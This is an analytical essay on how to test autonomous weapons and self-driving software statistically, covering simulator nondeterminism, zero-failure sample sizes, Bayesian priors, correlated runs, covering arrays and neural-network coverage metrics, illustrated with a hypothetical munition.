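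In a live trial, a complex system can appear to behave randomly. If a drone flies past the same tank twice, the light, angle and dust will differ slightly, and a sensitive network may produce different outputs. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook calls this practical irreproducibility, because testers may be unable to recreate the exact input. A simulator helps because it can store the image and present it again.

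Testers can still measure a complex system statistically if they choose its scenarios at random. Suppose they draw 10,000 scenarios from the conditions that the example munition will meet, and it makes a wrongful attack in five of them. Their best estimate is one wrongful attack in 2,000 searches, and they don't have to assume that the munition responds smoothly. How sure they can be of so small a number depends on the sample size. The estimate is also only an average over that mix of conditions, and it may be badly wrong if the mix changes. A commander can't use it to tell whether the munition is safe over a snowy village this afternoon. By contrast, testers can use the rocket results to predict the miss at each range, however often troops fire at that range. The AI guidebook accordingly recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, and deliberately searching for failures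 to find the worst cases.

### Why identical runs end differently

Some variation between runs is deliberate. A weapon's software may choose among manoeuvres at random so that an enemy can't predict them. The lift-dispatching program that Valle and colleagues tested searches for good lift assignments partly by trial and error, so it can send different lifts to the same passengers even in a deterministic simulator. Reusing the random seed repeats such choices exactly, along with the simulated gusts and camera noise.

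Other variation is accidental and isn't controlled by the seed. It often comes from timing. An autonomous vehicle runs several programs at once, and if a message about an obstacle arrives a few milliseconds late, the planning program works from the previous message. Some simulators make this worse by scheduling events according to the computer's own clock, so slow and fast machines produce different runs. The order in which parallel processors finish also matters, because it affects rounding. In the usual number format, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6.

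An error in the sixteenth decimal place can matter because it can grow. Suppose two runs of the example munition start one millimetre apart, and the difference doubles every minute. After the full 20-minute search, it would exceed a kilometre. A real autopilot corrects many such errors, so they won't usually grow this steadily. They can also grow suddenly, when a small difference makes the munition turn left around a wood in one run and right in the other.

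When several vehicles interact, small differences have more chances to grow. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin replayed a scenario in which another car cuts in front of the one under test. In some runs the other car got ahead before changing lanes and caused a severe crash. In others it changed lanes while still behind, and the tested car recovered from a lighter collision. Ten repeats produced six different outcomes. Repeated tests of a group of munitions that share information about targets could diverge in the same way.

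Several studies have counted how often this changes a test's result. Osikowicz and colleagues ran each of 220 scenarios ten times in CARLA, the self-driving simulator, and counted the collisions, red-light violations and other faults in each run. The counts changed between repeats in 96 scenarios, or 43.6%. They changed in only three of 1,000 scenarios in MetaDrive, a lighter simulator. The two experiments used different driving software and different scenarios, so they don't compare the simulators fairly. A known bug in how CARLA detects collisions may also have inflated the CARLA figure.

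*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) used the stricter criterion that a test's verdict must flip between pass and fail. Depending on the set-up, the share of tests that flipped ranged from 1% to the 74% already mentioned. The paper also compared running each random test once with repeating it and keeping the worst result. Repeating found between 12 and 888 more failures. Part of that gain comes simply from doing more runs, but it shows how many failures a single run per scenario can miss.

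In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) took the 658 of 6,158 generated driving scenarios that ended in a collision on the first run and repeated each one nine times. Only 471 of them, or 72%, ended in a collision in every repeat. Because the team repeated only scenarios that had already failed, this figure leaves out those that passed the first run but would have failed a later one.

Huai and colleagues also traced why the verdicts flipped. The module that plans the car's path is deterministic, but it received slightly different messages at slightly different times. By recording the messages and feeding them back to the module alone, the team reproduced the faulty plan for all 658 collisions every time. Such replay is very useful to an engineer fixing the fault, but it doesn't show how often the fault would occur on the road, because it removes the timing differences that determine whether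 the fault occurs.

Tests should include variation that will occur in war, such as gusts, sensor noise and delays in the munition's own processor. Testers should, if possible, remove variation that exists only in the simulator. In one of Amini and colleagues' examples, a simulated car drove normally in one run, but in another run of the same test it swerved off the road, crossed a car park and hit a building. Such behaviour may not occur in the physical world.

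Osikowicz and colleagues found a fairly simple way to tell whether the software or the simulator made two runs differ. They compared recordings step by step until they reached the first point at which the runs disagreed. If the software had received identical inputs and acted differently, the software was the source. Otherwise, the simulator was. In CARLA, the runs diverged within the first three observations in 217 of 220 scenarios, which suggests that the cause is the way the simulator starts up. A team that found the same pattern in a weapons simulator could probably remove much of the variation by fixing the start-up, without changing the weapon.

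### Training the same system twice

Training also adds variation, because it presents the examples in random order and usually starts with some parameters set at random. Two training runs on the same data can therefore end with different parameters and behaviour. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, instructs testers to take this into account. The manual doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, often in a simulator. This is a considerable gap for weapons that learn to manoeuvre this way.

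Average scores may hide differences between networks. Shaya trained every network three times, and in the experiments with viewing angles the typical spread in accuracy never exceeded 1.5 percentage points. This suggests that average accuracy varies little between training runs, but two networks with equal scores can fail on different images. Suppose that two versions of the example munition's software each label 9,900 of 10,000 images correctly, and that 60 of their 100 errors are the same. Each version then makes 40 errors that the other doesn't, so there are 80 images that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If one of those images shows a school bus, the choice of version determines whether the software labels it correctly.

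After training, a factory can copy the trained file exactly into thousands of munitions. A test of one copy applies to the others as long as their cameras and processors behave alike. If engineers retrain the software, even on the same data, the earlier results are good evidence of the new version's average accuracy but much weaker evidence of how it will perform in any particular scene. The engineers need to repeat the tests, starting with the scenes where the old version performed poorly.

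Identical copies also share their faults. Suppose 50 munitions search the same town, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a wrongful attack. If their errors were independent, two or more wrongful attacks would happen in fewer than one such mission in 800. But if the errors occur because the software misclassifies one kind of snow-covered bus as a tank, every munition that detects the bus from a similar angle may attack it. The average rate of wrongful attacks could be the same in both cases, so testing one munition at a time can't distinguish them.

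### The comparison with ordinary software

Some engineers reply that none of this is new, because nobody could ever test large conventional programs exhaustively either. They have a good point. A program with just two 32-bit numbers as inputs has about 18 billion billion possible combinations, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need 585 years. Conventional programs can also change their output abruptly, because a single comparison in the code may switch from one action to another, and they don't always behave the same way twice. *HIFuzz* (2023), which presents a method for testing drones, describes a fault that its developers spent months with. It spoiled about one real take-off in seven and never appeared in their simulator.

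The Department of Defense's AI guidebook largely accepts the comparison for AI whose rules programmers wrote by hand, which it calls "just software". It attributes the special difficulty of learned components to the lack of a predictive theory, not to the number of possible inputs. This seems right. Engineers can read a conventional program, find the line that sets a threshold at 300 metres and test on both sides of it. When they find a fault, they can often correct a few lines and work out what else those lines affect. A learned component has no such lines, and retraining it to recognise a snow-covered bus may change its response to a tractor, much as Shaya's extra images at 60° made the network worse on the vehicle types left out.

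In practice, the contrast is less sharp than this suggests. Nobody fully understands a program with millions of lines, and some of the difficulty comes from the task itself. Programmers can't write down a reliable rule for what a tank looks like from every angle in every kind of weather, so a hand-written recogniser would probably have strange failures too, and might well have more. In some cases, according to the guidebook, mathematical methods can also put a limit on a trained model's worst errors. The guidebook describes comprehensive testing as no longer feasible for many AI components, but the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from the same testing office, describes it only as very challenging.

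The difference is therefore probably one of degree, but it is large and varies between parts of the same weapon. In the example munition, engineers can read the code that keeps the aircraft inside its search area and choose a few tests at the boundary. They have no comparable way to choose a few images that would show whether the munition can tell a tank from a bus.

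## How many runs it takes to show that a failure is rare

Testers who can't choose a few informative images can draw scenarios at random, run them and count the failures. For the example munition, they want to show with 95% confidence that it makes fewer than one wrongful attack per 1,000 searches. A short calculation gives the number of runs they need if the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for another.

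### A test with no failures

Suppose the true rate of wrongful attacks is p. One search then ends without a wrongful attack with probability 1 − p, and n independent searches all do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in 1,000, a series of 100 searches will be clean about 90% of the time, so a clean series of that length is very weak evidence. A series of 1,000 will still be clean 37% of the time. To exclude rates of p or more with confidence 1 − a, testers need a series long enough that

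(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ a, which means n ≥ ln(a) ÷ ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a = 0.05 and p = 0.001, this is −2.9957 ÷ −0.0010005, or 2,994.2. The munition therefore has to complete 2,995 searches without a wrongful attack.

By the rule of three, the number of clean runs n needed to exclude a failure rate of p with 95% confidence is roughly 3/p, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Equivalently, after n clean runs, testers can exclude rates above about 3/n. For example, 300 clean runs are enough to exclude failure rates above about 1%, and excluding a rate of one in a million takes about three million.

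If testers allow one wrongful attack, they must add the probability of exactly one failure, np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, to the left-hand side. The requirement then rises to about 4,740 searches, or about 6,300 if they allow two. Five wrongful attacks in 10,000 searches give a best estimate of half the permitted rate. They still narrowly fail to support the claim, because a munition that failed at exactly the permitted rate would make five or fewer wrongful attacks 6.7% of the time.

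Allowing failures makes the test longer but makes a good weapon more likely to pass. A munition whose true failure rate is one in 10,000 would pass the zero-failure test 74% of the time and the one-failure test 92% of the time. Testers must choose which test to use in advance. If they plan for 2,995 searches but extend the series to 4,740 whenever they see one failure, a munition at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing, not 5%.

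If the software has to run in real time, 2,995 searches of 20 minutes take about 1,000 hours, or ten hours with 100 copies running at once. The same searches would take six years on a test range, at two flights a day and 250 days a year.

### Targets that testing cannot reach

Some requirements are far too strict to test this way. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

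Running tests faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs rarely. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a month could be tested in just 16 days if each input took a tenth of a second. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second and already uses most of its processing power, so its tests can't run much faster than real time. The example munition has the same problem, so its testers can save time only by running more copies at once.

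Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. The observer can therefore give it an even chance of running for a billion hours without failure only after it has already done so for a billion hours. Requirements this strict can be reasonable, because even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure in 30 years.

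Fixing faults doesn't remove the need for many runs, because the faults that cause frequent errors are found and fixed first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so testers can't simply count the old version's clean runs as evidence for the new one.

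The example munition's limit of one wrongful attack per 1,000 searches is lenient by these standards. It equals three per 1,000 hours of flight, which Butler and Finelli would class as low reliability, and neither paper rules out testing for it. But an army that launched 100,000 searches could make 100 wrongful attacks without exceeding the limit. The US military sets much stricter limits for weapons containing explosives and propellants, typically a chance of catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in ten million. Sparrow and colleagues note that the military relies on analysis because testing can't confirm such figures. Showing that the munition met a limit of one in a million would take three million searches without a wrongful attack, which would take 6,000 years on the range, or about 100 hours with 10,000 simulated copies running at once.

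### The argument over self-driving cars

In the best-known version of this calculation, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they match or beat the American rates for 2013, which were 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Their time estimates are for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

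| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| The car's own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

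The 275 million miles come from the same formula as the munition's 2,995 searches. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove safety by test driving alone.

Driverless Future, a website about self-driving cars, criticises the argument for treating deaths in isolation. It argues that a car that is much better than people at avoiding minor crashes is probably better at avoiding fatal ones too, and that minor crashes are common enough to measure. The site also objects that a mile on a motorway is easier than a mile in town, and that a company can correct a fault in every car at once, so the failure rate doesn't stay constant.

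Weapons testers can use the point about minor crashes. Suppose that one in 20 of the munition's locks on a wrong target leads to an attack. To show that it makes fewer than one wrongful attack per 1,000 searches, testers would then only have to show that it makes fewer than one false lock per 50 searches, which takes 149 searches without a false lock. But they can measure the one-in-20 rate only by observing many wrongful attacks, and the rate may change when engineers retrain the software.

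In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, Jones (2025) called the 400-year figure silly and asked why anyone would test only 100 cars. Jones calculated that 100,000 cars driving for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied that Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer can prove before cars go into mass use, and 100,000 cars on the road are already in mass use. Strigini compared this with airliners, most types of which turn out to be safe, though regulators have to decide whether a new type will be safe before it has carried passengers. Strigini accepts that the car and its surroundings change over time, but considers Kalra and Paddock's calculation useful because it shows how little the evidence supports even under ideal conditions.

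Waymo's cars have since driven almost that distance without a driver, covering 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. The company calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million of the earlier miles, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers.

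These are strong results for injuries, but Waymo still has too few miles to give a separate figure for fatal crashes. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was killed by another vehicle, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. If that death counts, whoever was at fault, the required distance rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* points out that the company's comparison also covers areas with practically no snow, leaves out motorways and doesn't adjust for the time of day.

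The miles accumulated, as Jones expected, but mostly after the cars had entered public service, which supports Strigini's distinction. The equivalent for an autonomous weapon would be to learn its rate of wrongful attacks by using it in war. The data would probably be worse, since there may be nobody at the scene to report what the weapon hit.

### Using evidence from before the test

The 95% in these calculations means that a munition whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that a munition that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough. To calculate that second probability, testers need a Bayesian method, which starts with how likely they consider each possible failure rate before the test (the prior) and updates this with the results.

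Few testers could honestly state a probability for every possible rate. The method of Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, asks for much less. Testers state their confidence, θ, that the system meets a design goal g that is much stricter than the requirement p. The method then assumes the least favourable prior consistent with that statement. After n clean runs, the worst case is that the system either only just meets its goal or only just misses the requirement, and the probability that it meets the requirement is at least

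θ(1 − g)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the example munition's engineers aimed for one wrongful attack in 100,000 searches. The number of searches without a wrongful attack needed to reach 95% confidence depends heavily on how likely it was, before testing, that the engineers had succeeded.

| Confidence before the test that the goal was met | Clean searches needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,191 |
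| 50% | 2,973 |
| 90% | 755 |
| 95% | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. The cars had to drive 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, when the researchers started with 90% confidence that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers, and 476 million when they started with 10% confidence.

In the last row of the munition's table, someone who is already 95% sure needs no test at all, so the prior needs evidence of its own. The maker's record could provide it. If a maker's previous n products all met their targets, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of doing the same, assuming no other knowledge. Justifying a prior of 90% would take eight successes out of eight. The products would also have to be similar, and someone would have to have established that each one met its target.

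Zhao and colleagues suggest another source for a strong prior, a simple safety component that engineers can check separately from the learned software. For example, the munition might have a small program that blocks any attack outside the search area. Engineers could be very confident that this program works, but it wouldn't stop an attack on a bus inside the area, so it justifies a strong prior only for some kinds of wrongful attack.

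A strong prior can also increase the number of miles needed. Zhao and colleagues found that supporting a limit of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death takes 3.9 billion miles with the 90% prior, but only 1.15 billion with a prior that treats all rates as equally likely. The 90% prior requires more because, after a death, their worst case is that a car that met its goal would be almost perfect. A death would be nearly impossible for such a car, so a single one is strong evidence that the goal was missed.

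### Runs that repeat one another

All these figures assume independent runs, and 3,000 runs can contain much less information than 3,000 independent ones. Suppose the testers write 100 scenarios and run each 30 times with different random seeds. If the munition mistakes a certain bus for a tank, it will probably do so in most of the 30 runs. A correlation of 0 would mean that one run tells testers nothing about the others in the same scenario, and a correlation of 1 that all 30 always end alike. For n runs in groups of m, with a correlation of r within each group, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent runs:

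n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 runs provide about as much information as 3,000 ÷ 15.5, or about 194, independent runs. If none of them fails, the testers can exclude only failure rates above about one in 65, not one in 1,000. They would need more than 46,000 such runs to support the original claim. These figures are approximate because the formula strictly applies to the precision of an average, but the correlation does reduce the information the runs provide.

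The correlation between runs of the same scenario is hard to measure in a successful test, because if every run passes, the results don't show whether failures cluster. Testers have to estimate it from other evidence, such as false locks or the failures of an earlier version. It may well be high. When Huai and colleagues repeated simulated drives that had ended in a collision, 72% of the scenarios ended in a collision every time. Drawing 3,000 different scenarios and running each once is therefore a much better way to estimate a failure rate than repeating a smaller number of scenarios. Repeats are still useful for investigating a particular failure.

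Failures can also cluster in time. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes how a system's surroundings can keep giving it inputs that it handles badly, or how one error can corrupt its memory and cause more. This is why the example munition's testers count searches rather than the 24,000 images in each search, since successive images are nearly identical. Testers should also clear the software's memory between runs, which is easy in a simulator.

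Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, calculated how far confidence in a system should change when its test results may not be independent. Sometimes the change is small, but sometimes assuming independence gives far too much confidence. In some cases, a record with no failures even justifies less confidence than a record with a few. If good and bad results come in long streaks, the testers may have seen only one good streak, whereas a few isolated failures are evidence against streaks. Salako and Zhao also point out that independence is always an assumption, even when there are good practical reasons for making it.

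### Failures shared by a whole force

Identical munitions share their faults, so a disaster is possible even if the estimated average failure rate is correct. Sparrow and colleagues warn that a shared fault could cause failures across an entire force at the same moment. In the American Statistical Association's *Exploring the Impact of Statistics in Automated Driving Systems*, the statistician Feng Guo similarly fears that an update could spread a software bug to millions of vehicles overnight.

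Suppose an army launches 1,000 of the example munitions every day, and they average one wrongful attack per 1,000 searches. If the failures are independent, the army can expect about one wrongful attack a day, and six or more in a day about once every four and a half years. Suppose instead that the munitions fail only when a low sun shines on wet snow, which happens on one day in 100, and that one search in ten then ends in a wrongful attack. The average is the same, but there are about 100 wrongful attacks on that one day and none on the other 99.

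A test that draws new weather for each run gives the same bound on the average failure rate in both cases. To bound the failure rate on the worst day as well, testers need 2,995 searches without a failure in snow, and another 2,995 in each other condition that might cause a shared failure. For 100 conditions, that makes 299,500 searches, or about six weeks with 100 copies running at once. The computing is affordable, but testers must already suspect that a condition such as low sun on wet snow needs to be tested separately.

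Loading different recognition software into different munitions would help, but probably less than one might hope. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so different programs tend to fail on the same ones. For example, a bus covered in snow may be hard for any software to recognise.

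### Where the bound applies

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They had never meant to set a fixed numerical limit on what testing could show, and they expected the limits to shift with technology. But once the number of runs is no longer the main constraint, other doubts matter more, including whether the test equipment and the program that scores the runs can be trusted. If the scoring program never detects a certain kind of wrongful attack, a million runs with no recorded failures don't show that such attacks are rare.

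Sparrow and colleagues go further and argue that statistical sampling won't work for complex autonomous systems, because nobody is likely to know how often each situation will occur, even without an enemy. The zero-failure bound holds however many situations are possible, but only for the simulator and the mix of scenarios that the testers use. Suppose 5% of real searches take place over roads full of harvest machinery, and the munition attacks a harvester in one in ten of those searches. That is five wrongful attacks per 1,000 searches overall. If the testers left harvesters out, they might run a million clean searches and conclude that the rate is below three in a million, when the true rate is more than 1,600 times higher.

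## Choosing which situations to test

The choice of scenarios can matter as much as the number of runs. Testers can't try every combination of conditions. The example munition's 15 factors at five levels each give 5¹⁵, or about 30.5 billion, combinations, and testing them all at one run per second would take 967 years. The munition's searches actually last 20 minutes, so even 10,000 copies of the simulation running in real time would need 116 years.

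The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems mentions billions to trillions of conditions, and this example is at the low end of that range. Three more factors with five levels each would bring the munition's total to 3.8 trillion. Each combination also covers many different scenes, because the levels don't specify where a bus is parked or which way it faces.

### Designed experiments, random draws and covering arrays

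In a designed experiment, testers change several factors in a planned pattern to measure how much each one matters. Suppose the munition recognises a plain tank at 800 metres in clear air and at 500 in fog, and a camouflaged tank at 600 in clear air. If the two effects simply added up, it would recognise a camouflaged tank in fog at 300 metres. Testing that combination gives 150, so fog and camouflage together shorten the range by more than the sum of their separate effects. Testers who changed only one factor at a time would have missed this because they would never have tested a camouflaged tank in fog.

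These plans can test many factors in few runs. A construction in Grömping (2026), *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*, gives a 16-run plan that can estimate the separate effects of 15 two-level factors if the factors don't interact. Testers usually run such a plan in random order so that the effect of a camera slowly warming up isn't mistaken for an effect of fog. Defense Department rules require statistical methods of this kind. These methods work best for quantities that change gradually, such as recognition distance, but an isolated failure of a learned component may barely change the average.

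The failure-rate calculations assume random sampling, in which each scenario is drawn by lot. If all five levels of every factor are equally likely, 50 random runs contain about 87% of all pairs of levels. The 2,995 searches in the munition's zero-failure test would contain practically every combination of three levels and about 99% of the combinations of four. But if the draws follow the frequencies of actual use, rare conditions may never occur together in the test. For example, if snow and a low sun each occur in one search in 50, independently of each other, there is a 30% chance that none of the 2,995 searches includes both.

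A covering array is a list of runs that includes every combination of levels for every pair of factors, or for every group of three or more if testers want a stronger test. The list below covers every pair among four factors with two levels each. The four factors have 16 possible combinations, but five runs are enough to cover the pairs, and NIST, the American standards agency, notes that no shorter list exists.

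| Run | Ground | Bystanders | Sun | Jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bare | None | High | Off |
| 2 | Bare | Bus | Low | On |
| 3 | Snow | None | Low | On |
| 4 | Snow | Bus | High | On |
| 5 | Snow | Bus | Low | Off |

The example munition has 15 factors with five levels each. These form 105 pairs of factors, each with 25 combinations of levels, so the tests must cover 2,625 combinations. Grömping describes a 25-run array that covers all such combinations for six five-level factors. According to *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019), seven such factors need 29 runs, so the munition's 15 need at least 29.

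Fifty runs are enough. Testers can sort the 15 factors into six groups and give each group one column of the 25-run array. Those runs then cover all 25 combinations of settings for any two factors from different groups. For a second set of 25 runs, the testers regroup the factors so that no two from the same original group are together again. The smallest possible number of runs for the munition is therefore between 29 and 50. The mathematician Charles Colbourn long maintained tables of the best known arrays, but they disappeared from Colbourn's university website in 2025, and only copies remain.

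A live test of every pair of factor levels would take 50 runs, or 25 days at two flights a day, which would be practical if the testers could control the weather. Testing larger combinations requires a simulator. NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists 5,024 runs to cover every four-way combination of 15 factors with six levels each, and factors with five levels need no more than that. With 100 copies of the simulator running at once, 5,024 searches would take 17 hours.

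### Whether failures come from few factors

A covering array finds a failure reliably only if a few factors cause it. The 50-run plan can include at most 50 of the 125 combinations of any three five-level factors. If the munition fails only when it encounters a bus on snow under a low sun, the plan may well miss the failure.

For conventional software, there is good evidence that failures involve few factors. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* gives the example of a fault that appears only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. Colbourn's *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* (2004) summarises a study of fault reports for three software systems. Testing all pairs could have revealed 70% of the faults and testing all triples 90%, but revealing the last ones required testing combinations of six. Among 109 medical devices recalled in the United States, testing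 all pairs would have been enough to reveal 97% of the flaws. NIST reported in a 2016 bulletin that no one, including its own researchers, had found a failure that involved more than six parameters.

NIST calls testing all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", but qualifies this with "within reason" and doesn't guarantee that it finds every defect. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, say this applies only if the software's behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. The munition's behaviour may depend on the order of 24,000 images. Training slides from SBA Research (2019), an Austrian research centre, list two further problems, timing and the division of values into levels. For instance, if testers used only wind levels of 10 and 15 metres a second, they would miss a fault that appears only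 around 12.

There is also reason to doubt that the pattern carries over to learned components. Kacker and Kuhn's *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* explains the pattern with a model of how programmers write code. A program branches when certain conditions are true, and most branches depend on only a few conditions. The model uses the distribution of these branches and the share of combinations that testing reaches, and it closely reproduces the observed faults. An image-recognition network has no such branches for telling a tank from a bus, so this explanation doesn't apply to it, though the pattern may still sometimes hold.

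Some failures do seem to need only one factor. In Shaya's radar experiments, changing only the viewing angle sharply lowered a network's accuracy. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites earlier work in which training data that covered more combinations produced a better model. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) considers covering arrays a good fit for testing image recognition in cars, but warns that a fault may depend on more factors than the array combines.

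The evidence for combinatorial coverage is still limited. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023), which uses such coverage to predict a classifier's errors, acknowledges published criticism of its use in deep learning. Studies in this area have often used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, according to *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022). These images lack the weather, camouflage and bystanders that an autonomous weapon could encounter.

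Testing every pair can also miss problems because a bad combination usually makes a learned component fail more often, not every time. Shaya's network was still right about 57% of the time at the untested angles. Suppose a certain pair of levels leads the munition to a wrongful attack in one search in ten. The 50-run plan covers every pair, but each appears only about twice, so the plan has just a 19% chance of revealing the problem. Testers would do better to run each row of the array many times, with the vehicles, trees and people in different places.

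### Coverage measures for neural networks

Testers can also ask how much of the software they have tested. For ordinary programs, they often use code coverage, the share of the program's lines that ran during the tests. This measure is nearly useless for a neural network, because almost any image makes the computer run the same lines.

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates. A neuron is one of the network's small calculating units, and a test activates it by raising its output above a chosen threshold. The 10,000 test images of MNIST covered 57.7% of the neurons in one network, 76.4% in another and 83.6% in a third. The standard test set for a collection of files used to detect malicious software covered 100%. A tester aiming for full coverage would have stopped there, but the network could still make mistakes, because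 a few inputs can activate every neuron and leave almost all combinations of neurons untried.

Researchers responded with finer measures, many of which appear in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022). One divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced during training into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another counts outputs beyond that range. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a different approach, which measures how unusual an image is for the network. This approach records the pattern of outputs across many neurons and calculates either how far it is from the patterns that the training images produced or how likely it would be among them. A snow-covered harvester might produce a pattern in the munition's network far from any produced in training,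 which would suggest testing more such scenes.

Most of the studies that checked whether test sets with higher coverage find more faults had discouraging results. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) found no clear positive relationship for five coverage measures based on the network's structure. In a further experiment with a sixth measure, the researchers built 200 test sets of 1,000 images each, with different shares of adversarial examples, which are images that fool the network. The correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial examples was −0.54, on a scale from −1 to 1. A tester who picked the set with the highest coverage would therefore tend to get one with fewer adversarial examples.

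Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated an earlier comparison by Yan and colleagues and confirmed that generating images to raise neuron coverage reveals fewer defects than gradient-based methods, which use the network's mathematics to calculate the most damaging change to an image. But retraining a network on the gradient-based images did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven tests had found. The two approaches may therefore find different kinds of defect, which is a reason to keep some coverage-driven tests.

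These experiments mostly concern artificially altered images, so they don't settle whether coverage helps to find natural failures, such as misreading a bus in the snow. But they do mean that a contractor's claim of 95% neuron coverage is poor evidence that a weapon recognises its targets reliably. A scene's distance from the training data is probably more useful, mainly as a warning that the scene needs attention.

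### Coverage and representativeness

Coverage is how much of the range of possible situations the tests have sampled. Even perfect coverage wouldn't give testers the failure rate in war, because that rate also depends on the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of situation occurs in actual use. Representativeness is how closely the tested situations match that profile. A covering array tests snow as often as bare ground, which helps testers find failures in snow but makes the average failure rate across the tests a poor estimate for a country where it rarely snows.

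Suppose testers run 10,000 searches in each of four settings. The table below applies the results to two invented campaigns.

| Setting | Wrongful attacks in 10,000 searches | Share of searches, summer campaign | Share of searches, winter campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open farmland | 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Woodland | 4 | 12% | 20% |
| Villages without snow | 20 | 6% | 40% |
| Villages in snow | 90 | 2% | 20% |
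| **Expected wrongful attacks per 1,000 searches** | | **0.43** | **2.7** |

The same munition, tested in the same simulator, appears to meet its limit of one wrongful attack per 1,000 searches in the summer campaign but to exceed it by a wide margin in the winter one. A maker who reported only the summer average would be telling the truth but would badly mislead a buyer preparing for the winter campaign.

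Testers should therefore report the result for each setting, so that a commander can recalculate the average for a new campaign without new runs. In the summer campaign, for example, the munition would exceed its limit if snowy villages replaced enough farmland to make up more than about 8% of searches. The separate results also show the highest rate that any mixture of the four settings could produce, which is the worst setting's rate of nine per 1,000. All these figures have sampling error, and the calculation assumes that the scenes tested in each setting are typical of it.

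Makers of self-driving cars can spend years recording traffic in the city where their cars will drive, but an army buying munitions doesn't know where the next war will be, in which season it will start or how many refugees will be on the roads. Records of past wars help a little with terrain and weather, but less with the enemy's vehicles. Troops may also give the weapon another job, and the enemy has every reason to change the profile. Troops may first use a munition against columns on open roads, then over towns once the enemy moves there. The guidebook warns that coverage problems get worse when developers build a system before anyone has settled how troops will use it.

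An army can partly control the profile by restricting the weapon. If it forbids launches over villages and in snow, the last two rows of the table no longer count, as long as troops obey the rule. But the restriction has to depend on something the operator knows before launch, so a rule against flying over farmland with harvesters would be much harder to follow.

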